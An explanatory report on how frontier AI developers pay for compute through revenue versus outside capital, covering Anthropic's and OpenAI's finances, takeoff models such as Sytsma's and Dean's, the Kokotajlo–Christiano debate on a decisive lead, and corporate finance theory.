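# Outside capital versus own earnings in paying for frontier AI compute

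## How AI developers pay for compute

Compute is the processing power that AI developers use to build and run their models, supplied by data centers full of specialized chips. It is a very large expense for the few frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that compute is the biggest operating expense at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

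*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), written for the research organization Epoch AI, describes a feedback loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, revenue buys compute, and compute improves the AI. If revenue were the only source of money for compute, the developer with the most revenue could outspend its rivals every year and steadily pull ahead of them. But AI developers have never relied on revenue alone. Investors, cloud companies, chip suppliers, lenders and governments have also paid for compute, often for developers that were behind. If one developer earns more than its rivals, does it end up with more compute, or do outsiders make up the difference?

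The revenue leader here is the developer with the highest revenue at a given time, and a follower is any developer behind it. The leader can change quickly. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, earned far more than Anthropic in 2025, but by the end of July 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year against a little over $40 billion for OpenAI, on You and Bye's figures. The revenue gap is the leader's revenue divided by a follower's, in this case about 1.6. The compute gap is the same ratio for compute spending or computing power.

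### What compute is for, and who owns it

AI developers use compute to run experiments, train new models, and answer customers' requests with finished models, which is called inference. Inference spending rises with sales and can pay for itself. Experiments and training come before any sale, so a shortage of cash mainly affects them. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, with revenue of $4.5 billion. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI spent about $16 billion on compute that year, roughly half of it on research and training. Smaller developers can spend far more on research and training compute relative to their revenue. The Chinese company Z.ai spent $183 million on it in the first half of 2025, when its revenue was $27 million.

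OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all the chips they use from cloud partners. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reported that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 30, 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use data centers that their parent companies mostly own, though Meta has also signed several large cloud contracts. SpaceXAI similarly gets its compute from SpaceX. The largest data center operators, known as hyperscalers, are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. Most other companies in this business rent from them or compete with them.

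Renting and owning differ mostly in who has to provide the money up front. A typical AI data center with one gigawatt of electrical capacity costs $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. An owner needs the $38 billion before the data center can start operating. In Epoch AI's model, the total cost spread over the life of the equipment, including the cost of capital, is about $8.5 billion a year, or $13 billion if the chips last only three years and $7 billion if they last seven. A renter pays roughly the yearly cost plus the landlord's margin, while the landlord and its lenders provide the $38 billion.

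Another Epoch AI estimate puts the capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, because cooling and other overheads use some of the facility's electricity. For scale, OpenAI used an estimated 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

Some developers get more compute for the same money than others. Google designs its own chips and pays no margin to an outside cloud, and Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's compute may cost less than half as much as rented Nvidia chips of equal power. To compare companies' computing power rather than their spending, Epoch AI converts each company's chips into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

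### The accounting identity

Whatever a developer spends on compute in a given year has to come from somewhere, and the possibilities fit on one line:

*compute spending = customer revenue − other costs + new outside capital − cash saved*

Every term is an amount of cash over the same period. Other costs include salaries, data, marketing and interest. Cash saved is the change in the developer's bank balance, so it is negative when the developer draws on its reserves. The developer's own earnings are revenue minus other costs, which is the cash from customers that it can spend on compute. (This is looser than the accounting term "retained earnings", which is accumulated profit that a company has not paid out.) Outside capital is money for compute that does not come from the developer's customers, including a parent company's funds.

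Suppose a leader has revenue of $50 billion and a follower has $20 billion, and investors prefer the follower:

| $ billion | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Customer revenue | 50 | 20 |
| Other costs | 15 | 10 |
| Own earnings | 35 | 10 |
| New outside capital | 10 | 30 |
| Cash saved | 5 | 0 |
| Compute spending | 40 | 40 |

The leader has 2.5 times the follower's revenue, but the two companies spend the same amount on compute. If neither had outside capital and both spent everything they earned, the leader would spend 3.5 times as much on compute as the follower. This ratio is higher than the revenue ratio because the follower needs more than 40% as many researchers as the leader, despite having only 40% of its revenue. If each company received $30 billion of outside capital and the leader saved nothing, the leader would spend $65 billion on compute and the follower $40 billion, a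 ratio of about 1.6. To match the leader's spending, the follower would need $25 billion more outside capital than the leader, the full difference in their own earnings, unless the leader saved some of its money.

In 2025, Anthropic had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and operating expenses of $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to Reuters figures from a draft of the company's share prospectus, relayed by Dina (2026) in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. Other costs, at about $5.3 billion, exceeded revenue, so on these figures outside capital paid for all of the compute and a little of everything else. The cash position was probably somewhat better, because accounts include some costs that involve no cash, such as pay in shares. By the second quarter of 2026, revenue exceeded compute costs, at $11.6 billion against $5.6 billion.

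The last term, cash saved, is easy to overlook and can be very large. By Mowshowitz's count in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. A developer may not spend investors' money on compute until several years after raising it.

Company accounts do not use this identity. Operating cash flow is the cash a company produces by running its business, before investment spending. Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips and data centers. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex, and when it is negative, the shortfall is called cash burn. A developer that rents compute pays for it out of operating cash flow, while one that owns its compute pays for most of it through capex. Free cash flow is the fairer comparison because an owner can look far healthier than a renter on operating cash flow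 while buying the same amount of compute.

### Where outside capital comes from

The simplest way for a developer to raise money is to sell shares. It never has to repay its shareholders, and if it fails, they are paid last and usually lose everything. The developer receives cash only from the sale of new shares. In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before its stock market debut, the company proposed to sell about 801 million new shares, while existing holders would sell another 24 million, from which Anthropic would receive nothing. Sovereign investment often works the same way, except that the buyer is a state-owned fund, so any loss reduces public wealth. Such funds may also pay for data centers in their own countries, where the government may want the industry as much as the financial return.

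Lenders, unlike shareholders, expect interest and repayment. If the developer fails, they have first claim on its remaining assets and lose only what those assets don't cover. Interest adds to the developer's costs in every later year, so a loan that narrows the compute gap today makes it harder to keep the gap narrow. Some investments combine features of debt and equity. Amazon's stake in Anthropic, which Fortune (2026) put at about $74 billion on paper, was partly preferred stock and partly convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares.

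A young company with heavy losses may struggle to borrow tens of billions of dollars in its own name. It can instead use a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company created for a single transaction. The SPV borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to the developer, whose rent repays the lenders. If the rent stops, the SPV's owners lose money first, then its lenders. The lenders can try to lease the chips to someone else, but chips become outdated quickly, and new tenants would be hard to find after a developer's collapse. Lenders may therefore ask for a backstop, a promise by a financially stronger company to cover part of their losses.

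AI developers sometimes get financing from a financially stronger company that sells them chips or cloud services. In this arrangement, called supplier financing, the supplier invests in its customer, lends to it or guarantees its debts. In April 2026 Amazon announced a $5 billion investment in Anthropic, with up to $20 billion more to follow, and Anthropic promised to spend at least $100 billion on Amazon's technology over ten years. *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that Microsoft had paid OpenAI $11.9 billion of a promised $13 billion by the end of June 2026, and that OpenAI had agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Some of the supplier's money comes back to it as sales, so the investment costs less than it appears to. But the supplier also has more to lose if its customer fails. If OpenAI failed,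 Microsoft would lose the value of its stake, a very large customer and whatever OpenAI had not yet paid it, which was $6 billion at the end of June.

Google DeepMind, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI need none of these arrangements in their own names, because a parent company pays. The parent's managers, rather than outside lenders, decide whether to fund the lab, and the parent's shareholders bear any loss. DeepMind's funding can be seen as outside capital because it does not come from DeepMind's customers, but for Alphabet it is largely earnings from its own advertising business. A parent's funds are also limited. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the five hyperscalers' combined capital expenditure was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on their reserves.

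### Three traps in the figures

Much of the reporting on AI companies quotes a run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. When a company is growing quickly, its run rate is much higher than the revenue it has earned. Anthropic's run rate climbed from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, but its revenue for the year was about half the final figure. That revenue fell well short of the year's $7.3 billion compute bill, even though the final run rate exceeded it. The gap between run rate and revenue was larger in 2026. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports quarterly revenue of $4.7 billion, then $11.6 billion, then $16.8 billion. The total for those nine months was about $33 billion, while the run rate had reached $65 billion by July.

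Compute commitments cause even larger errors. A commitment is a contract to buy or rent compute over future years, and the developer may not have paid anything yet. Dina's account of the draft prospectus gives the lowest estimate of Anthropic's total, $518 billion. Forlini gives $542 billion to $567 billion, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives up to $750 billion, including chip leases. Some of these contracts begin as late as 2031, and some run for twenty years. Spread evenly over a decade, the lowest estimate comes to about $52 billion a year, roughly seven times what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in 2025.

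About 80% of Anthropic's total commitments in the draft were either non-cancellable or payable whether or not it used the compute. By contrast, Kahn points out that many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. A commitment is best thought of as a claim on future revenue and future outside capital, and a supplier can show it to its own lenders when it wants to build.

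Developers' revenues are also hard to compare because cloud companies resell their models, and developers account for those sales differently. Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for compute, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026), and all three resell its models. When a customer buys Claude through one of them, Anthropic books the full price as revenue, then records the compute and the cloud company's cut as expenses. OpenAI books only the share it receives. Before 2026 that was 20% of sales through Microsoft, which paid for the compute. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of those sales.

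Suppose a customer spends $100, running the model costs $40, and the developer and the cloud company split the remaining $60 equally. The developer reports $100 of revenue and $40 of compute spending under Anthropic's method, but $30 of revenue and no compute spending under OpenAI's. It has $30 left for research in both cases.

Epoch AI estimated that cloud companies sold roughly $1 billion of Claude in 2025 and kept $360 million. If Anthropic kept about the same amount, which fits reports that the two sides split the gross margin roughly in half, OpenAI's accounting method would have reduced Anthropic's revenue for the year from $4.5 billion to about $3.9 billion. It would also have reduced the reported compute bill. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in reported 2026 revenue is therefore somewhat overstated, by an amount that depends on the share of its sales now made through cloud companies.

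## What takeoff models assume about who pays for compute

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from doing some useful work to being able to do almost all of it. Researchers build takeoff models to estimate how long this period would last, how fast the economy would grow, and whether one country or company could finish far ahead of the others. Compute is a central input in most of these models, so researchers need a rule for how much money is spent on it.

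A takeoff model can show a revenue leader outspending its rivals only if it includes at least two developers and makes each one's compute depend on its own income. Published models rarely do both. Some have no separate developers, and the model with the clearest loop from income to compute covers whole economies rather than individual developers.

### RAND's model of two competing economies

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks when an early lead in artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any task a person can) would fade and when it would keep growing. Sytsma models two competing economic blocs, a leader and a follower. The equations could also describe two countries, but Sytsma does not apply them to companies.

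Each bloc makes a single product with capital, human workers and AI, and AI can replace workers in every task. Sytsma tracks the gap between the blocs in the quality of their AI (*x*), how widely they deploy it (*z*), their AI hardware (*h*) and their income per person (*y*). The gaps are logarithms of ratios. A gap of zero means the blocs are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much as the follower, and 1.39 means it has four times as much. Three equations give the rate at which the first three gaps change each year:

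- Quality: *dx/dt = φ + λ₁x + β · min(z, h)*
- Deployment: *dz/dt = ξ + ρx + λ₂z − τ · max(z − h, 0)*
- Hardware: *dh/dt = ψ + μy + λ₃h*

The symbols φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts 3 to 24 months and then fades. A value of 0.5 for one year puts the leader about 65% ahead. The three λ terms are usually negative, which makes gaps shrink as the follower copies the leader and catches up. At a λ of −0.14, a gap halves in about five years. Only λ₁ can be positive, in which case better AI speeds up AI research so much that a lead in quality becomes self-reinforcing, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion.

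The remaining terms link the gaps to one another. Running more AI provides experience that improves it (β), and better AI leads to wider use (ρ). If the leader's deployment gets too far ahead of its hardware, the hardware shortage holds deployment back (τ).

The term *μy* represents payment for compute. A bloc with a higher income adds hardware faster, and μ sets how much faster. No term represents hardware funding from the other bloc or anywhere else. Sytsma mentions investment by competitors as one reason a hardware lead may fade, so λ₃ includes some catch-up spending. But λ₃ is constant, so it does not change when investors become more willing to fund the follower.

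#### How a temporary lead compounds

Once the head start is over, the lead grows, whatever its size, if the reinforcing terms outweigh the fading terms. A positive λ₁ is always enough when hardware is plentiful. Even with a negative λ₁, the lead can grow through what Sytsma calls a development flywheel, in which deployment improves AI and better AI increases deployment. This happens if *βρ > λ₁λ₂*.

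When hardware is scarce, the lead can grow through money instead. Higher income pays for hardware, hardware allows more deployment, deployment improves the AI, and better AI raises income again. Sytsma calls the result a hardware moat. It is the same loop that You and Bye describe for AI companies, with a bloc's income in place of revenue. If ordinary capital adjusts quickly, the lead grows when

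*βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ)*

For a negative λ₁, this rearranges to *μ > λ₁λ₃ / (β − λ₁)*, so the lead fades unless income feeds into hardware at some minimum rate.

Two of Sytsma's illustrative scenarios fall on opposite sides of this threshold. In the "stable gap" scenario, leads in quality and hardware each fade at 15% a year and learning from deployment is weak (β = 0.2). The threshold for μ is then about 0.064, and Sytsma sets μ at 0.05, so the lead slowly shrinks. In the "development flywheel" scenario, leads fade faster, at 20% a year, but learning is very strong (β = 0.9). The threshold drops to about 0.036, and μ is 0.1. When hardware is the bottleneck, the logarithmic gap eventually grows by about 15% a year. At that rate, a twofold lead becomes fourfold in four and a half years and sixteenfold in nine.

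If the follower received outside capital regardless of its income, its hardware would depend less on that income. The next section makes this change.

#### Capital markets favor the leader

Sytsma does model finance for ordinary capital, meaning machines, buildings and everything else that is not specific to AI. With *k* for the gap in ordinary capital and α for capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3, the income gap is

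*y = αk + (1 − α)(x + z)*

When hardware is scarce, *h* replaces *z*.

In the "fast" version of the model, capital quickly adjusts to each bloc's productivity. If both blocs pay the same for capital, *k* and the income gap both equal *x + z*. Suppose the leader is twice as productive as the follower. With equal capital, it would have about 1.6 times the follower's income, but once capital has adjusted, it has twice as much. Well-functioning capital markets therefore widen the gap in these equations, because the leader can put more capital to profitable use. Skeptics expect the opposite, and Sytsma's introduction lists capital mobility among the forces they think will erode a technological lead.

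Sanctions, political risk or government policy can also make capital more expensive for one bloc than for another. A follower with cheap enough capital could in principle match the leader's income, but if the leader were twice as productive, the leader's cost of capital would have to be about five times the follower's. This cost includes depreciation, which Sytsma puts at 7% to 12% a year. Even if depreciation were only 7% and the follower could borrow at a real interest rate of zero, the leader would have to borrow at a real rate of about 28%.

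In the "slow" version, each bloc builds up capital from its own savings, and both save the same fraction of income. This is close to a pure own-earnings assumption. The assumption delays the growth of the income gap, but when hardware is plentiful it cannot stop a lead that would otherwise grow. In both versions, finance affects AI hardware only indirectly, by changing a bloc's income, and no lender buys chips for the follower.

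#### What the simulations found

Sytsma had little evidence for many of the parameters and so drew their values at random from wide ranges. λ₁ ranges from −0.30 to 0.50, and β and ρ range from 0 to 1. The range for μ, 0.003 to 0.1, corresponds to spending between 0.3% and 10% of GDP a year on AI infrastructure. The low end is close to the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025, and the high end resembles a wartime mobilization.

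Across 4,000 simulations, the lead eventually faded in about a fifth. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. That outcome was more common with a longer head start and with fast capital:

| Length of head start | Reached a 100-fold gap, fast capital | Reached a 100-fold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
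| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

If the gap were 100-fold, a follower that relied on its own income could not catch up with the leader. Sytsma calculates that, with μ at 0.1, the leader would spend as much on hardware in one year as the follower's whole economy produces in ten years.

However, money was rarely the main cause. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λ₁, meaning that better AI directly sped up AI progress. This is partly because the chosen range made about five-eighths of the λ₁ draws positive. Of the roughly 1,500 runs with a negative λ₁, 82 (about 5%) reached a 100-fold gap, 80 of them through the loop from income to hardware. These runs also took longer. In a shorter article with the same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median of about 14.5 years without an intelligence explosion and about 10 years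 with one.

Sytsma also tested two ways for the follower to respond once the leader's income was five times its own. The more effective one was a package of controls that slowed the leader's research and limited its hardware. Its strongest version prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of those with one. The other package, which restricted the spread of the leader's AI, did worse in both cases. Neither response gave the follower more money, so the simulations did not test whether generous funding for the follower would work as well.

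These numbers are hard to apply to AI companies. A large economy pays for most of its investment out of its own income, while a company can raise money from investors around the world. The top of Sytsma's range is 10% of income a year, but Anthropic spent about 160% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in 2025. Two developers in the same country can also seek money from the same investors, which two rival blocs may be unable to do.

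### The AI 2027 compute forecast

AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its projections of who would have how much compute come from Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025). Unlike Sytsma, Dean considered named companies and gave several of them wealthy backers.

Dean expected the leading developer's compute to grow 40-fold by December 2027. A factor of about 10 would come from growth in the world's stock of AI chips, from the equivalent of 10 million H100s in March 2025 to 100 million. Dean based this on supply-chain estimates that chips would become 1.35 times as efficient each year and factories would produce 1.65 times as many, with advanced packaging and high-speed memory as the main bottlenecks. Any developer that kept its share of the world's chips would get this 10-fold increase. The remaining factor of four would come from the leader raising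 its share from 5% to 20%.

For illustration, Dean assumed that OpenAI would stay in the lead. Its main American rivals also gained share:

| Developer | Share of world AI compute, end of 2024 | Forecast share, end of 2027 | Main support in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 20% | Revenue, Microsoft |
| Anthropic | 4% | 11% | Revenue, Amazon |
| xAI | 2% | 12% | Revenue, Elon Musk |
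| Google (AI development) | 6% | 16% | Google's own data centers |
| Meta (AI development) | 4% | 6% | Meta's own data centers |

In this forecast, the combined share of the world's AI compute held by these five rose from 21% to 65%, largely taken from smaller companies and from other uses inside Google and Meta. The ratio of OpenAI's compute to Anthropic's grew from about 1.3 to 1.8. But its ratio to xAI's fell from 2.5 to about 1.7, because Dean expected xAI to have spent about $100 billion on hardware by 2027 with Musk's help. A rich backer could therefore more than make up for a follower's lower revenue.

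Outside capital did not always help followers, though. Dean explained Anthropic's smaller share of compute in 2024 by its lower revenue and number of users, "and therefore access to capital". By this reasoning, investors use revenue to decide which developers to fund, so outside capital adds to the leader's advantage. Dean also expected Meta's share of all AI chips, including those it used for other purposes, to fall because revenue from its mostly open models would be too low to justify building as fast as its rivals. The shares are Dean's judgments about each company, and the forecast has no equation for these effects.

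Dean also projected the leader's finances, starting from OpenAI's revenue in 2023 and 2024:

| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4 | 14 | 45 | 140 |
| Compute cost | 6 | 16 | 40 | 100 |
| Revenue minus compute cost | −2 | −2 | 5 | 40 |

The leader needed outside capital in 2024 and 2025, when its revenue did not cover compute. From 2026 revenue exceeded the compute bill, but the $5 billion left over would have covered little of its salaries and other costs. By 2027 the leader could have paid for most or all of its compute from its own earnings. Dean also expected the leader to start building its own data centers in late 2026, spending about $90 billion, and thought this plausible because its revenue run rate would reach $50 billion by the end of that year.

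These figures held up fairly well, though the revenue figures did so for a different company. The forecast of $16 billion for compute in 2025 matches Epoch AI's later estimate of what OpenAI spent. Anthropic passed the $50 billion run rate by July 2026, before OpenAI did, and its revenue for the first nine months of the year put it on course to beat Dean's forecast of $45 billion for 2026.

Dean was further off on how much of the leader's revenue would go to compute. The forecast implies about 89% for 2026. Compute costs at Anthropic, the actual leader, were about 48% of revenue in the second quarter, so it had much more revenue left for other costs and further compute than the forecast implied.

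### Models with one pot of money

Economists and forecasters often model AI investment for the whole economy at once. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The median result was about three years. Davidson's model follows the largest training run in the world, whichever developer carries it out:

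*effective compute = software quality × computing power per dollar × dollars spent*

The model assumes that spending on compute follows a schedule. Once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, the world "wakes up" to its value. Total spending on compute then doubles about every three years, and the share that goes to the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a limit. Spending also grows faster as AI raises economic growth. If growth in world GDP rises from 3% to 7%, growth in spending on the largest run also rises by four percentage points.

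Davidson says in a footnote that the money could come from AI companies reinvesting their revenue or from outside investors impressed by demonstrations, but that the model does not work out the details of either. Davidson also lists as a limitation that the model includes no incentive to invest. The model's growth rates are based partly on historical cases where demand for an industry's output suddenly jumped, such as munitions in wartime.

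In *GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, investment responds to incentives, but a single imaginary planner makes all the decisions. The planner chooses how much the economy saves and how much of that goes into compute, research and other capital. The aim is to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. As AI automates more work, output rises and the planner has more to invest. Expanding quickly is costly, but the planner never has to persuade a lender or sell shares.

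Two optional settings model some of the reasons real investors hold back. One makes the planner ignore part of the benefit of research to the rest of society, so it invests too little. The other makes the planner uncertain about how much work a given amount of compute will automate, and lets it learn as results come in. Both settings change how much the economy invests in total, but not how the money is divided among companies. Epoch AI used a planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about market structure, and left other possibilities for later work.

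Neither model can show one developer getting ahead of the others, because neither includes more than one developer. In both, revenue from a successful AI product raises the income of the whole economy, which then buys more compute, regardless of which company sold the product. A modeler could divide the total among companies afterwards, as Dean did with the world's stock of chips, but the shares would depend on the modeler's judgment. These models are more useful for estimating how much money could be available to all developers together.

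Other researchers do model competing companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that compete for commercial leadership and share the risk of a catastrophe. In the model, the takeoff lasts 18 months if the labs race and 69 months if they follow a common rule on how much they put into research. Gan's main results are about the speed and danger of the race.

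### Could investors keep one project ahead?

People were debating who would fund a leading AI project several years before AI companies had large revenues. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that even in a gradual takeoff, one project could still gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let it take over the world. Kokotajlo described the opposing view as holding that other projects would always be only slightly less powerful than the frontrunner, and that coalitions would form to balance it. Supporters of that view often cited the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

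Kokotajlo argues that during the Industrial Revolution, a country with technology 30 years ahead of its rivals could probably have conquered them. If progress during an AI takeoff were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years might be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. A project could lengthen its lead by keeping its discoveries secret, since it could build on its own ideas as well as everyone else's.

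Critics argued that a project that kept its technology secret would earn less than its competitors, buy less compute and fall behind. Kokotajlo answered that investors and parent companies could cover the losses for several years, and pointed to DeepMind, which was then losing its parent about a billion dollars a year. On this view, a leading project with outside capital does not have to earn its own money.

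Christiano argued that if having more compute than any other project could bring enormous power, it would be a gigantic market failure for the world to spend so little on it, since investors would have every reason to put in more. The same reasoning suggests that they would fund rivals, because a project in second place would also be worth far more than the cost of its compute. The leader could stay ahead on money alone only if investors kept preferring it or rivals ran out of investors to approach. Christiano accepted that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could.

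Fast economic growth would also make it harder for a project to rely on investors' money. A backer rich enough to fund the leading project one year might be comparatively poor three years later, unless the project had started to earn money. Kokotajlo acknowledged this problem, and suggested that a government could avoid it by taxing the growing economy to pay for a secret project.

Kokotajlo later withdrew the original argument, for a reason unrelated to money. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* distinguishes a lead measured in ideas from one measured in time, using the example of two identical cars that join a highway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If a strong wind provides 90% of both cars' acceleration, the distance grows only slightly and the time gap shrinks dramatically. The wind represents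 public discoveries that every project can use. If most progress comes from them, a leading project will find it very hard to stay three years ahead throughout a takeoff.

Money that reaches every developer equally has a similar effect on the compute gap, as in the previous section's worked example. But the review also lists a force in the other direction: a project known to be in the lead finds it easier to attract talent and investment. Dean made the same assumption about Anthropic in 2024. If it is right, investors will not spread their money evenly, and the leader may get more than its rivals.

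The models and arguments above make these assumptions about finance:

| Model | Number of developers | Source of funds for compute | Can a follower raise money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sytsma | Two economies, with no separate companies | Each economy's own income | Only for ordinary capital, and capital markets favor the more productive economy |
| Dean | Five named US companies and a Chinese national effort | Revenue, cloud partners, parent companies and Elon Musk | Yes, but higher revenue makes it easier |
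| Davidson | No separate developers; one largest training run | A share of world GDP, from revenue or investors | Does not arise |
| *GATE* | No separate developers; one planner | The savings of the whole economy | Does not arise |
| Kokotajlo | Several unnamed projects | Sales, investors or a parent company, discussed in words only | Yes, but the leader finds it easier |

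## When outside capital can offset a revenue lead

The takeoff models mostly assume a rule about who pays for compute rather than deriving one. Corporate finance economists have asked since the 1950s whether it matters where a company's money comes from. They started with a market in which it doesn't matter, and much of the later work is about why real markets differ.

### A market where the source of money is irrelevant

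In *The Cost of Capital, Corporation Finance and the Theory of Investment*, Modigliani and Miller (1958) proved that in a perfect capital market, whether a project is worthwhile does not depend on whether the company pays for it by borrowing, selling new shares or using profits it has kept. The company should go ahead if the project's expected return is at least as high as the return investors could expect from other companies with the same kind of risk.

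Using a company's own cash therefore has a cost. Suppose a company has $100 to spare and its shareholders could earn 10% elsewhere at similar risk. If it invests the $100 at 8%, it earns $8 a year, and investors who require 10% will pay only $80 for that income. The shareholders would have been better off with a $100 dividend.

Cheap loans don't change the answer either. In one of Modigliani and Miller's examples, a company without debt expects to earn $1,000 a year, and its shares are worth $10,000 because investors require a 10% return. It then borrows $100 at 4% and invests it at 8%. The company is now worth $10,080, but lenders are owed $100 of that, so the shares are worth only $9,980. They lose value because the debt makes them riskier, which outweighs the extra income.

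In another example, the company has some debt and sells 20 new shares at $5 each to pay for a project that returns 12%. The share price rises to $5.02, so the existing owners gain even though outsiders provided all the money.

The proof relies on arbitrage. If two companies had the same expected profits but different total values because one had more debt, investors could sell the expensive company's securities and buy the cheaper one's. They could borrow or buy bonds themselves to recreate their previous mix of debt and shares, and they would earn a higher income. Their trades would push the two values together.

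In such a market, a follower with a good enough plan for a data center could always pay for it, however small its revenue. Modigliani and Miller's result therefore implies that the leader's extra cash would give it no advantage in paying for compute. The leader could still use compute more profitably, and investors could favor it for being more productive, as they do in Sytsma's model.

Modigliani and Miller's result requires investors to agree on expected returns and managers to act in the shareholders' interest. They also discussed cases where financing does matter. Tax rules that let companies deduct interest make debt slightly cheaper. Lenders worried about a heavily indebted company tend to impose restrictions and eventually refuse to lend instead of raising the interest rate, because a higher rate would make bankruptcy more likely. Owners who know about an excellent project may not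 want to sell shares at a price that doesn't yet reflect it.

For that last problem, Modigliani and Miller suggested borrowing first and selling shares after the project had raised earnings. The owners could also issue debt that converts into shares, or put the project in a subsidiary with its own financing. AI developers have since used convertible notes and separate financing companies on a very large scale. Modigliani and Miller thought that owners would pass up a profitable project for lack of acceptable financing only in small or new firms, and OpenAI and Anthropic are new, though no longer small.

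### Why own cash can be cheaper

Myers and Majluf (1984), in *Corporate Financing and Investment Decisions When Firms Have Information That Investors Do Not Have*, worked out what happens when managers know more than the people buying the shares. In a new example of their argument, an AI developer's existing business is worth either $400 billion or $200 billion. The managers know which, but investors think the two values are equally likely. The developer can spend $100 billion on a data center that will be worth $110 billion.

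If it sells shares to pay for the data center, investors will value the company at $310 billion before the new money comes in, counting $300 billion for the average business and $10 billion for the gain on the project. They will want about 24% of the shares for their $100 billion. If the business is really worth $400 billion, the whole company will be worth $510 billion after the project, and the original owners' 76% will be worth about $386 billion. The owners would have had $400 billion by doing nothing, so managers who act for them will not build the data center.

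Investors can work this out too, so they will conclude that a company willing to sell shares is probably the weaker one and will pay less for them. The stronger company misses a $10 billion gain that it could have had with $100 billion of its own cash. It would sell shares only if the data center were worth at least $124 billion.

Loans cause less trouble than selling shares, because a lender who expects full repayment doesn't need to know exactly how much the company is worth. Companies whose value is hard for outsiders to judge should therefore use their own cash first, then borrow, and sell shares last, a ranking economists call the pecking order.

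AI developers' managers see training results and unreleased models before most investors do, so investors probably demand a discount on the developers' shares. This gives a revenue leader an advantage because it can pay for more of its compute without persuading investors. The advantage is limited if investors and managers both expect compute to be worth several times its cost, because even a badly underpriced share sale will then leave the existing owners better off. A backer that can inspect the developer's unreleased work, as a close cloud partner might, may also demand a smaller discount.

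### When a rival can affect the funding

Investors often fund a young company in stages and stop if early results are poor. This limits their losses and gives the managers a reason to work hard. Bolton and Scharfstein (1990), in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*, showed that staged funding also gives a rival a reason to make the results poor. The rival cuts its prices, the young company's profits fall, and the investors withdraw. Investors can discourage this by promising to keep funding the company after poor results, but then the managers have less reason to work hard. The best contract is a compromise between deterring the rival and motivating the managers.

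In 1958 the economist John McGee disputed an older theory that a rich company could undercut a poorer one until the poorer one ran out of money. He argued that investors would support an efficient company through a price war, and that the larger company would lose more because it sold more. If a leader with $60 billion in annual revenue cut prices by 10% and a follower with $30 billion matched the cut, the leader would lose $6 billion a year and the follower $3 billion, assuming neither sold more.

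Bolton, Brodley and Riordan explain in *Predatory Pricing* why investors may not fund a company through a price war. Investors can see that profits have fallen, but they often can't tell whether a price war or bad management caused the fall. Even if they could, a contract that excused losses from a price war would be hard to enforce, because a court would have to establish the cause. The problem is worse for new companies, because they often lose money at first even when they are well run.

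Their main example is a cable television company that challenged a monopoly in Sacramento, California. The newcomer started with a $6 million loan and built a network that could serve 5,000 homes, as a first step into a market of 400,000. The monopoly cut its prices drastically and used other aggressive tactics. The newcomer signed up only a handful of customers and stopped connecting new ones after eight months. It eventually shut down the network, abandoning nearly $5 million of investment. It sued for predatory pricing, and the two sides settled during the trial for $12 million.

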